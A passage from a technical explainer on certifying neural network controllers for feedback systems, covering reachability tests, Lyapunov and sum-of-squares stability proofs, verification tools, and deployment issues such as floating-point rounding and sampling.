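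The shape of the candidate accounts for much of the rest. At the corner (ε, ε), the next value of x₁ is 2.4ε + u. To stay in the box, this value must be at most ε, which requires u ≤ −1.4ε. Since u cannot go below −1, ε can be at most 0.714. At 0.714, a suitable command exists at each of the four corners, and weighted averages of these commands work everywhere else in the box. So 0.714 is the largest half-width that any controller could achieve with a box of equal sides, and DeepSDP certified 91% of it.

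The test's result was thus close to the best possible for a box. A larger certified region would need a different shape, such as a slanted polytope whose corners avoid the states where x₁ and x₂ are both large and have the same sign. The facet tests can check any such polytope, but someone has to propose it first. States outside the certified box may also be safe, since proving that the box is invariant does not show that the states around it are unsafe.

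### Linear programs instead of semidefinite programs

The recursion does not depend on semidefinite programming. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, kept it but replaced each semidefinite program with a linear one. Their method, Reach-LP, works as follows for each facet direction a:

1. Use bound propagation to find two linear functions of the state that enclose each command over the current set.
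2. For each command, take the upper function if it pushes the state in direction a, and the lower function otherwise.
3. Substitute these functions into the plant's equation, which gives a linear upper bound on a·x⁺ in terms of x.
4. Maximise this bound over the current set with a linear program.

In the scalar loop, the upper function combines the chord above y₂, which is (1 − x)/2, with a line below y₁. If that line has slope 1, then u ≤ (1 − x)/2 − x, and adding 1.5x gives x⁺ ≤ 0.5, the same bound as the semidefinite test. If it has slope 0, the bound is x⁺ ≤ x + 0.5, which can be as high as 1.5, and the proof of invariance fails. The method is fast partly because it fixes such slopes before using the plant model.

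Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the double integrator over five steps, using a network with two hidden layers of 5 neurons. They also split the initial set into 16 parts and followed each part separately. They measured the error by dividing the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, then subtracting 1:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
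| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 parts | 347.14 | 19.35 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, 16 parts | 9.87 | 19.87 |

Without splitting, Reach-LP was about 30 times as fast as Reach-SDP, but its error was four times as large. With splitting, Reach-LP had a tenth of the error of unsplit Reach-SDP and took half the time. Splitting also helped Reach-SDP, but it then took 35 times as long as split Reach-LP for an error less than 3% smaller, so the choice of relaxation hardly affects the error for this network once the parts are small.

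Reach-SDP's error of 206 is measured relative to the true reachable set, which is tiny by the last step because the controller pulls the states together, so even a small excess produces a large error. Reach-SDP and both split versions still verified that all states end in the goal box, and only the unsplit Reach-LP failed. Everett and colleagues point out that better facet directions would tighten the bounds from both methods, so the comparison does not show the tightest bounds Reach-SDP can give.

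The difference in speed grew with depth. For networks with one to ten hidden layers of 5 neurons each, Reach-LP took between 0.6 and 0.74 seconds. Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds for the ten-layer network, which has only 50 neurons.

Reach-SDP handles clipping more fully than Reach-LP. When a larger command would increase the objective, Reach-LP can cap the command at its upper limit and still solve a linear program. Also raising commands that fall below the lower limit up to that limit would make the problem non-convex. If the upper function falls below the lower limit, the true command could be larger than the bound, so Reach-LP stops with an error. This never happened in the experiments, but it could with a controller that saturates in both directions.

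The number of parts grows quickly with the number of state variables, so a tighter test may be better than more splitting for a plant like the quadrotor, if the network is small enough.

### Working backward from the target

Forward analysis finds the states that the closed loop can reach from the initial states. Backward analysis starts from a target set and finds the states that can lead to it. In the scalar loop, the state halves at every step, so the backward sets of the target [−0.1, 0.1] are [−0.2, 0.2] one step back, [−0.4, 0.4] two steps back, and so on.

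Whether the computed set should over-approximate or under-approximate the true one depends on the target. For an unsafe region, it must contain every state that might lead there, while for a goal it must contain only states that are certain to reach it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, published in March 2026, computes both kinds of set for plants that can be nonlinear and subject to disturbances.

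To enclose the states that might reach an unsafe region, the method finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among all states whose next state can lie in that region. It solves a mixed-integer linear program for each value. These values define a box, which is loose at first because the approximation of the plant has to hold over the whole operating domain. The box is smaller than that domain, so the method uses it as the new domain and repeats the calculation. On a rigid-body attitude control benchmark, this refinement made the enclosure about 200 times smaller.

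Given a goal, the method shrinks a candidate box until forward analysis proves that every state in the box reaches the goal. If the plant is linear, facet tests could provide this proof, with the candidate box as the input set and the goal as the safe region.

The combined strategy runs forward for most of the horizon and backward for the last few steps. If the forward set lies entirely inside the set of states that are certain to reach the goal, the reach property holds. For the avoid property, every forward set must miss the unsafe region, and the last one must also miss all the backward sets. Forward analysis alone proves both properties in a single run, while the combined strategy needs a run for each. For medium-sized controllers, the times in seconds were:

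| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | Combined, reach | Combined, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Simple car | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

For the car, proving both properties with the combined strategy took 521 seconds instead of 1,158, although the backward part covered only the last 3 of 50 steps. On the other two benchmarks, the combined strategy took longer overall. It was faster for proving the rigid body's avoid property alone, so it can be useful when that is the only property of interest. The experiments used splits of the horizon fixed by hand, and where best to split it is still an open question.

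### Current closed-loop tools

A yearly competition compares programs that verify neural network controllers in closed loops. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four participants in the latest round, whose results appeared in July 2026. Judging by their descriptions, none uses semidefinite programming. CROWN-Reach and immrax build on bound propagation. JuliaReach carries zonotopes through the network, and CORA uses a curved version of them. A zonotope is a symmetric polytope described compactly by a centre and a list of directions.

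CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant, each made up of a polynomial in the initial state and an error interval. Unlike a plain polytope, a Taylor model can preserve the connection between initial and later states from step to step. Taylor models also suit the benchmarks, since most of the 12 plants are nonlinear and all but one, an aircraft example, have continuous-time equations.

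The programs are fast on easy problems. In one benchmark, they must determine whether a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. All four programs verified that the car does, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, although immrax assumed that the controller acts continuously. In the 2021 comparison, Reach-SDP needed 20 seconds for five steps of a controller with 10 neurons. The plants and computers differ, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

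The growing overestimate of the reachable set still causes trouble on harder problems. CORA took 33 seconds on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only after the initial set was shrunk to a hundredth of its width in each uncertain variable. The controller's training can matter as much as the choice of program. On a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training accounted for whole sets of states.

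No program solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, even though its plant is linear. The simulated trajectories looked stable, but CORA's reachable sets grew uncontrollably within the 40-second horizon. JuliaReach proved safety only with the range of initial velocities halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety limit, under which the permitted speed rises with the distance from the other spacecraft.

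Reach-SDP was designed for linear plants like the one in the docking problem, but the docking controller's two layers of 256 tanh neurons would require a matrix with 517 rows, compared with about 70 for the quadrotor in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The test would have to run at each of 40 steps, and the safety limit would first have to be replaced with conservative linear or quadratic constraints. A semidefinite program could still help with part of the problem, for example by tightening the bounds at the steps where the faster methods lose the most precision.

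Nobody entered a semidefinite test in the competition, so the results don't show how one would have performed. They show that the programs in regular use rely on faster relaxations, set descriptions that keep track of the initial state, and splitting. The controllers were small by the standards of network verification, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but the largest are still much larger than any network on which anyone has demonstrated Reach-SDP. For forward reachability, semidefinite programming is now mainly a research method, most useful for small controllers on linear plants.

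## Stability, disturbances and nonlinear plants

An invariant set keeps the state within its limits forever, but the state may never settle. Suppose the controller for the scalar plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u returns −2.5x. The next state is then −x, so a state that starts at 1 jumps between 1 and −1 forever. This loop is safe for limits of −1 and 1, but it never gets closer to zero. The opposite can happen too. In the loop

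x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂

every trajectory tends to zero, but from (1, 1) the first variable rises to 2.5 on the way and breaks a limit of 2.

An equilibrium is a state where the loop remains once it gets there. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to it. For the unstable plant in the DeepSDP experiments, this region cannot contain any state with x₂ above 2.5, because x₂ keeps rising from there.

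### Lyapunov functions

The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The usual choice is

V(x) = (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*),

where x\* is the equilibrium and P, from here on, is a positive definite matrix. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. If V falls at every step from inside the ellipsoid, trajectories that start there remain there and converge, so the ellipsoid is invariant and lies in the region of attraction.

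For the two-variable loop above, V = x₁² + 8x₂² is a Lyapunov function. Starting at (1, 1), V falls from 9 to 8.25 and then to 5.56, even though x₁ rises at first.

### Local sectors in a scalar loop

Let the network be a single tanh neuron, so that x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x). The state converges to zero if it starts with |x| < 1.915 and diverges if |x| is larger. The sector from 0 to 1 is too loose to prove convergence from any nonzero state, because it permits a neuron output of 0, which would make the state grow by half at each step.

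For |x| ≤ 1.5, however, tanh(x)/x is at least 0.603, so the sector from 0.6 to 1 is valid. With w = tanh(x) and V = x²,

(1.5x − w)² − x² + 5(w − 0.6x)(x − w) = −4(w − 0.625x)² − (3/16)x².

The first two terms are the change in V. The third is the sector constraint with a multiplier of 5, and it is non-negative for |x| ≤ 1.5. V therefore falls by at least (3/16)x² at each step.

The argument fails outside that range because the sector constraint is false there. From x = 3, for example, the state moves to 3.5 and keeps increasing. A proof that uses local sectors must therefore also show that the state stays in the range where they hold. In one dimension this is automatic, since |x| shrinks whenever x² does. With more variables, V can decrease while one variable grows in magnitude, so the test needs a separate condition to keep the state in range.

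### The method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, turned this reasoning into a semidefinite program for linear plants and networks of any depth:

1. Run the network at the equilibrium to find each neuron's pre-activation vᵢ\* and output wᵢ\*.
2. Choose a number δ and assume that every first-layer pre-activation stays within δ of its equilibrium value. Interval arithmetic then bounds the neurons in the later layers.
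3. For each neuron, compute a local sector with slopes αᵢ and βᵢ and its tip at (vᵢ\*, wᵢ\*).
4. Search for P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 that make V decrease, given these sectors.
5. Require the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 to lie within the range assumed in step 2.

With Δ for the difference from the equilibrium value, the condition in step 4 is

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero. Both x⁺ and the pre-activations are linear in the state and the neuron outputs, so the left side is a quadratic form whose matrix depends linearly on P and the λᵢ. For two state variables and 64 neurons, the matrix has 66 rows.

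Each sector must have its tip at the equilibrium because V does not change there. A sector with its tip elsewhere would generally add a positive amount at the equilibrium, and the inequality would fail. Placing the tips at the equilibrium also removes all constant terms, so the vector no longer needs a final 1.

For step 5, let Wᵢ be row i of the first layer's weights. On the ellipsoid, the pre-activation of neuron i differs from its equilibrium value by at most √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), so the requirement is WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ². A Schur complement turns this into a linear matrix inequality, in which the matrix with rows (δ², Wᵢ) and (Wᵢᵀ, P) must be positive semidefinite. In the scalar loop with δ = 1.5, the condition becomes P ≥ 1/2.25, which keeps the state between −1.5 and 1.5.

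The proof is by induction. If the state is in the ellipsoid, every neuron is in its assumed range, so the sectors are valid and V decreases. The next state is therefore also in the ellipsoid.

Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of P to get a large ellipsoid, but they have to search for δ separately. A small δ gives tight sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a small region. Increasing δ allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, until eventually no P satisfies the conditions.

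Engineers still use this combination of sectors and a Lyapunov matrix. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies it to a neural network that regulates the frequency of a small power grid.

### Disturbances and uncertain parameters

Gusts, friction and sensor errors push the state around at every step. If a disturbance d has a known bound, that bound is one more quadratic constraint. Take the scalar loop that halves its state and add a disturbance of at most 0.5, so that x⁺ = x/2 + d. Then

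(x⁺)² − 1 + ½(1 − x²) + 2(¼ − d²) = −(x/2 − d)².

The multipliers are ½ for the constraint on the present state and 2 for the constraint on the disturbance. The right side is then never positive, so a state between −1 and 1 stays there. This bound is tight, since a constant disturbance of 0.5 holds the state at 1. The same disturbance means that convergence to zero can no longer be guaranteed, only confinement to a band.

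Another option is to bound how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances. With V = 2x² in the same loop,

V(x⁺) − V(x) = 4d² − x² − 2(d − x/2)².

If x starts at zero, summing over time shows that the total of x² is at most four times the total of d². The amplification from d to x, or gain, is therefore at most 2.

An uncertain parameter enters in a similar way. Suppose an actuator delivers (1 + θ)u instead of u, with θ between −0.25 and 0.25. The error q = θu then satisfies 0.0625u² − q² ≥ 0, so q becomes one more entry in the vector and the inequality gets its own multiplier.

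The extra row takes little computation, but the description loses information, because the inequality does not require θ to be constant. Consider the loop

x₁⁺ = 0.9(1 + θ)x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.9(1 − θ)x₁, with θ between −1 and 1.

For any constant θ, two steps multiply both variables by 0.81(1 − θ²), so the loop is stable. If θ alternates between 1 and −1, the state (0, 1) moves to (1.8, 0), then to (0, 3.24), and keeps growing. Quadratic constraints on the errors θx₁ and θx₂ hold whether θ is constant or alternating, so no multipliers can prove stability, even when θ is known to be constant.

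Integral quadratic constraints recover some of this information. They require a quadratic expression in the signals to be non-negative when summed over time. The signals can first pass through a filter with memory, which links one time step to the next. Yin and colleagues applied these constraints to a neural network controller that keeps a car in its lane at 28 metres per second. The network had 64 tanh neurons, and the steering had unknown dynamics with a gain of at most 0.1.

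Yin and colleagues also applied such a constraint to the neurons, using the slope restriction to compare each neuron with itself one step later. Adding it to the sector constraints raised the largest workable δ from 0.67 to 1.4. At δ = 0.6, it raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume grows with the square root of this determinant, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large. Yin and colleagues incorrectly state that the volume is proportional to the determinant itself. The added constraint requires a filter state for every neuron, so P needs at least 68 rows instead of 4, and its number of unknown entries rises from 10 to 2,346 or more.

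### Bounding a nonlinear plant by a sector

A sector can also bound a nonlinearity in the plant. Gravity pulls on an inverted pendulum in proportion to sin(θ), where θ is now the angle from upright. Yin and colleagues write sin(θ) as θ minus a remainder and treat the remainder like another neuron. For angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, the remainder θ − sin(θ) lies in the sector from 0 to 0.087. They also bound the clipping of the motor torque with a sector, and a containment condition keeps the angle in its assumed range. With these constraints, they certify an ellipsoid for a controller they trained by reinforcement learning, which has two layers of 32 tanh neurons.

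This approach keeps the test a single semidefinite program, but the sector loosens quickly as the range of angles widens. For angles up to a half turn, the remainder's sector runs from 0 to 1, which permits anything from no gravity to a pull proportional to the angle.

### Sum-of-squares programs

If the plant's equations are polynomials, the proof can use them exactly. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) describe each neuron of a ReLU network by the same equality and two inequalities as Reach-SDP. They add the plant's equation as a polynomial equality and a second copy of the network, evaluated at the next state. The program then searches for V and polynomial multipliers that prove V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ ‖x‖². The multipliers on inequalities are sums of squares, while those on equalities can be any polynomials.

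V may also depend on the neurons' outputs, which makes it a different polynomial on each piece of the network. This is sometimes necessary, as with the plant x⁺ = −0.4x + u and the controller u = 1.6·max(0, −x). Positive states move to −0.4x, and negative ones move to −2x. Every two steps multiply the state by 0.8, so the loop is stable, but no multiple of x² is a Lyapunov function, because the state −1 moves to 2. With y = max(0, −x), the function V = x² + 4y² works. Along the trajectory −1, 2, −0.8, 1.6, its values are 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.56.

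A solution that holds for all states proves global stability, but one that holds only on a limited set does not prove stability without a further check. Detailleur and colleagues illustrate this with the unstable loop x⁺ = 2x on the set |x| ≤ ½. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 falls by at least x² at every step from this set, but only because V has a peak at zero and the state moves away from it. Earlier versions of the method therefore solve a second program to find a level γ such that all states with V(x) ≤ γ lie in the set, and then check that V(0) < γ. No γ meets both conditions in this example, because V is zero at x = 2, which lies outside the set.

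Their July 2025 paper adds a shortcut for sets already known to be invariant, for example from facet tests. Trajectories cannot leave such a set, so if V is bounded on it and falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step, the sum of ‖x‖² over all steps is finite and the state tends to zero. V does not need to have its minimum at the equilibrium.

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues followed in October 2025 with *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, which uses a sequence of semidefinite programs to enlarge the estimated region of attraction directly. Because tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, both papers also propose replacing it with an activation function that has a similar shape and an exact polynomial description. This helps only if the engineer trains the controller with the replacement. Two numerical examples demonstrate the wider choice of networks and the improved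 region estimates. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) applies the two-step procedure to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. Its motors are too weak for any controller to stabilise it from every state, so the aim is only a local certificate.

The size of the program depends heavily on the degree of the polynomials. For a plant with two state variables, one command and 64 neurons, the two copies contain 134 variables. The main matrix has 135 rows if the proof uses only quadratic terms and 9,180 if it uses all terms up to degree four. This difference may explain why the October paper cites earlier work as evidence that the approach scales to large networks, while advocates of bound propagation list sum-of-squares methods among those that scale poorly.

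### Bound propagation with branching

α,β-CROWN combines the bound propagation of α-CROWN with branching. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from May, explain how to use it for controllers. The program treats the whole expression V(x⁺) − V(x), including plant, network and Lyapunov function, as one long calculation. For the sine in a pendulum's equations, for example, it uses chords and tangents as linear bounds. When it splits the box of states, it can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

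The program accepts only boxes as input sets, while a region of attraction normally has the shape of a level set. Demanding that V fall everywhere in the box would usually be too strict. For a box B and a level ρ, Li and colleagues instead check that every x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is not in the region of interest;
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in B, for a fixed κ > 0.

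A state in B with V(x) < ρ must satisfy the second condition. Its successor is then also in B and has a lower V, so the same argument applies at every step.

A disturbance d becomes an extra input with its own range. The set V(x) ≤ ρ is invariant if V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(d) and ψ(d) never exceeds κρ, because every state in the set then has a successor with V at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. For the loop x⁺ = x/2 + d, choosing κ = ½ and ψ(d) = 2d² gives the same interval as the multipliers did.

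Two limitations remain. A semidefinite program solves for P, but this program only checks a given V, so V has to come from training or another method. Near the equilibrium, both sides of the inequality approach zero, which leaves no margin for error in the bounds. Engineers therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and need a separate argument there, such as a stability test on the linearised loop.

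### Both methods on one pendulum

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, April 2026) compares the two approaches on a pendulum whose torque limit is just above what is needed to hold it horizontal. The controller is a recurrent network with eight ReLU neurons and two internal states. In one experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the torque limit acts on the pendulum, and the certificate must also bound the gain. In the other, the actuator has an unknown error of up to 25% of the command. The matrix inequalities represent this error as a quadratic constraint. α,β-CROWN represents it as 0.25 times the command times an extra input between −1 and 1, so the constraint holds automatically.

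The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity, with the total computation time:

| Method | Disturbance: area | Time (minutes) | Actuator error: area | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

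The first two rows use the same loop and the same quadratic V, so the 51-fold difference in the disturbance experiment comes entirely from how the methods represent the sine and the clipping. A search for counterexamples found violations just beyond an area of 8.2, so α,β-CROWN certified almost all of the region that this V allows.

However, the comparison puts matrix inequalities at a disadvantage, because Junnarkar and colleagues fixed P in advance and used the semidefinite program only to find the largest level ρ. Choosing P together with the multipliers might have enlarged the area of 0.16, but it probably would not have closed such a large gap, since the sectors would be as loose as before.

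In the last two rows, V is a quadratic multiplied by a factor that a small network computes. Training looks for states that violate the conditions and removes the violations by adjusting V and, in the last row, the controller too. The starting controller and V still came from matrix inequalities, which took two seconds to check, so the two methods work well in sequence.

In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) also consider existing methods' estimates of the region of attraction generally conservative. They instead build stability into a learned model by correcting its equations so that a jointly learned function V must decrease. The model's region of attraction is then exactly the set where V is below 1. This guarantee applies only to the model, and the physical system it imitates may behave differently.

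### A plant with infinitely many state variables

In November 2026, Biazetto and colleagues used matrix inequalities to certify a plant whose state is a whole profile, such as the temperature along a rod. Splitting boxes is not an option for such a plant. The profile in their reaction-diffusion process is a sum of infinitely many wave shapes, called modes, each of which grows or decays at its own rate. In their example, the first two modes grow at rates of about 20 and 0.3 per second, the third decays at a rate of 39 per second, and all later modes decay faster.

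The network's only inputs are the two growing modes, but its command excites all the others, an effect known as spillover. A certificate for those two modes alone would not account for spillover. Biazetto and colleagues add the remaining modes to the Lyapunov function with a weight γ. They bound the spillover by a multiple of the squared command and include this bound in the matrix inequality. With two modes in the model, the sum that determines the multiple is 0.099. Including the third mode reduces it to 0.067, and the certified region grows.

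A smaller γ also enlarged the region for the same controller, because the controller does not use the fast modes and so they never influence the first two. However, a smaller γ weakens the bound on how far the profile can deviate before it settles. The certified decay rate is also modest, at 0.01 per second, so the bound on the deviation halves only every 69 seconds.

The training alternates between fitting the network to an MPC and updating the certificate, and a weight in the objective balances the two. When Biazetto and colleagues raised this weight from 1 to 50, the certified region grew, but the loop responded more slowly than the MPC. Convergence of the training does not certify the controller, because the problem is not convex and the sectors change with the network's weights. The researchers therefore fix the final network, recompute its sectors and solve the matrix inequalities again.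 Only a controller that passes this test counts as certified. The controller computes a command in 8.3 microseconds on average, compared with 17.3 milliseconds for the MPC.

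## From certificate to deployed system

When a solver reports that a test is feasible, it has found multipliers for a matrix that describes a model of the loop. The machine itself is safe only if five further premises hold:

1. The multipliers have the right signs, and their matrix really is negative semidefinite.
2. The computer on the machine returns the outputs of the network in the proof, or outputs close enough to them.
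3. The plant moves as its equations predict, between samples as well as at them.
4. The state lies in the input set.
5. The network receives the true state, or an estimate whose error the proof allows for.

A computer can settle the first premise completely. The others need engineering evidence as well.

### Repairing an approximate answer

Solvers stop once the remaining errors fall below a tolerance, so a multiplier that should be zero can come back slightly negative. This is enough to "prove" a false limit. Take the single neuron y = max(0, x) with inputs between −1 and 1, whose largest output is 1. Suppose a solver with a coarse tolerance returns 0.9995 for the interval constraint, 1.999 for the ReLU equality and −0.001 for y ≥ 0, with the limit d = 0.9995. Then

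2(y − 0.9995) + 0.9995(1 − x²) + 1.999y(x − y) − 0.001y
= −0.9995(x − y)² − 0.9995(y − 1)².

The matrix is exactly negative semidefinite, but y ≤ 0.9995 is false at x = 1. The proof fails because it is valid only if every constraint term is non-negative, and the term −0.001y is negative at x = 1.

The repair has three steps:

1. Set every negative multiplier on an inequality to zero. Multipliers on equalities can stay as they are.
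2. Rebuild the matrix M from the remaining multipliers and find a number ε > 0 that its largest eigenvalue does not exceed.
3. Use the bounds on the inputs and neurons to find a number R that ‖ξ‖² never exceeds, where ξ is the stacked vector of inputs, neuron outputs and the final 1.

The remaining constraint terms are all non-negative, so the eigenvalue bound of Dathathri and colleagues applies:

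c·f(x) ≤ d + εR/2.

Here the added term only has to compensate for the solver's error. In the example, removing the negative multiplier raises the largest eigenvalue from 0 to just under 0.000334. Since x², y² and the final 1 are each at most 1, R = 3. The repaired bound is 0.9995 + 0.000501 = 1.000001, which is valid and almost tight.

The correction is larger for networks with many neurons or large outputs. With 300 neurons whose outputs can each reach 100, R is about three million, so even ε = 10⁻⁷ adds 0.15 to the bound. If that is too much, one can run the solver with a slightly lower limit than the machine needs, which leaves room for the correction.

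Stability tests have no limit d to raise. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix for V(x⁺) − V(x) is even slightly positive, V might increase near the equilibrium, so all the eigenvalues must be strictly negative.

### Checking the matrix exactly

A program that computes ε in floating-point arithmetic also makes rounding errors. Exact rational arithmetic avoids them. Every stored weight and multiplier is a fraction, so a checker can rebuild M from them exactly. It then applies Gaussian elimination to −M. Elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so every result is also a fraction. If all the pivots, the diagonal numbers that elimination produces, are positive, M is negative definite.

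Suppose the neuron's limit is 1.001 and the multipliers stay at 0.9995 and 1.999. The rows of −M are (0.9995, −0.9995, 0), (−0.9995, 1.999, −1) and (0, −1, 1.0025). The pivots are 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0025 − 1/0.9995, which is about 0.002. All three are positive, so y ≤ 1.001. With the false limit of 0.9995, the last pivot would be about −0.001, so the checker would reject the certificate.

The fractions get longer as elimination proceeds, which is manageable for the 70 rows of a small controller but slow for many hundreds. Interval arithmetic is faster, and is safe if the program always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If the lower bound of every pivot is positive, the proof is complete. This method cannot confirm a pivot that is exactly zero, so it needs a certificate with some slack. For a ReLU network with a box of inputs, any limit above the smallest provable one has such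 a certificate.

No equation relates the multipliers to one another, so one can round them to short fractions before the check. At worst, this gives a slightly larger eigenvalue. The checker should recompute the neurons' ranges with the same careful rounding.

### The network on the machine

Even an exact check applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed controller normally uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change the result.

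Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verification result. They trained image classifiers to resist small input changes and checked them with MIPVerify, an exact verifier. For each of several standard implementations of the same network, they found images that the implementation misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The verified margin in these cases was close to zero. By also choosing the network, they obtained wrong results from CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation.

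Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network (theoretical soundness) without being sound for the network as it runs on a particular computer (practical soundness). They also built networks whose deployed behaviour differed arbitrarily from the verified model, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack. They point out that verification in exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too. The same reasoning applies to semidefinite certificates, which are also proofs about the real-number network.

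Rounding error is much easier to bound in a small controller with fixed weights. In single precision, rounding changes the result of each operation by at most a fraction 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When a neuron adds n products and a bias, each term is rounded at most n + 1 times, whatever the order of the additions. The error this neuron introduces is therefore at most about (n + 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the terms' absolute values.

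Take a network of the same shape as the small double-integrator controller, with two inputs and layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Suppose the inputs are at most 5 in absolute value, the biases are at most 1, and the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most 3. Each layer then multiplies the error it receives by at most 3 and adds its own, while the ReLU adds none:

| Layer | Largest sum of absolute values | New error | Total error |
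|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 16 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Second hidden layer | 49 | 0.000032 | 0.000041 |
| Output | 148 | 0.000053 | 0.00018 |

If the certificate proves that the command is at most 0.999, the deployed command is at most 0.9992. This holds on any processor that follows the single-precision rules, provided no number grows too large to store. For an invariant set, the rounding error acts as one more small disturbance.

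The bound depends on the weights, so an engineer who receives a network from an outside supplier has to compute it from the delivered weights. If the bound is large, the certificate has little value for the deployed network. When the processor, the precision and the order of operations are all fixed, interval arithmetic that follows exactly those operations can give a tighter bound. Szász and colleagues prove this approach sound for sums when the order is known. They know of no method that is sound when the order can vary at random, as it can on parallel hardware. The error bound above still holds in that case because it covers every order, but this also makes it loose.

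Fixed-point numbers are another option, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which restrict the weights to a small set of numbers. Integer additions give the same result in any order, as long as the sum does not overflow. But quantising changes the network, so the certificate must use the quantised weights and allow for any rounding between layers.

### Between the samples

A discrete-time certificate covers only the sampling instants. Suppose the double integrator is at position 4.9 with velocity 0.5, and the controller applies the command −1 for one second. Its position after s seconds is

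4.9 + 0.5s − 0.5s².

At the next sample the position is 4.9 again, so both samples respect the limit of 5. But after half a second the object is at 5.025.

For this plant, a simple margin extends the guarantee to the times between samples. If T is the sampling interval and s is the time since the last sample, the position differs from the straight line through the two neighboring sampled positions by us(T − s)/2, which is at most |u|T²/8 in size. With commands between −1 and 1 and a one-second interval, the object can overshoot by at most 0.125. So if the position is proven to be at most 4.875 at every sample, it never exceeds 5. With a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds, the required margin is only 0.00125.

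This calculation assumes that each command takes effect on time. If the computer takes a tenth of a second to compute a command, the previous command keeps acting in the meantime, and the next velocity becomes v + 0.1u₋ + 0.9u, where u₋ is the previous command. The plant is still linear, so the test can cover a known delay by treating u₋ as an extra state variable. An unpredictable delay is harder to cover because the coefficients vary with it.

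The equations can also be wrong. In the scalar loop x⁺ = 1.5x + u with u = −x, suppose the true factor is 2.1 instead of 1.5. The next state is then 1.1x, and a state that starts at 1 leaves the certified interval in one step. Measurements of the plant can give a range for the factor, and the test can treat the factor as an uncertain parameter within that range.

### States outside the certified set

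A certificate guarantees nothing if the machine starts outside the input set or an unexpected force pushes it out. In the DeepSDP experiments, the certified box extends only to 0.65 in each state variable. If a disturbance moves the second variable to 2.6, that variable passes its limit of 5 within 18 steps, whatever the controller does.

Before each command, a run-time monitor checks whether the measured state lies in the certified set. For a polytope, this takes one inequality per facet, which is far less computation than running the network. If the state is outside the set, the monitor can switch to a backup controller, so the engineer no longer has to assume that the state is always inside.

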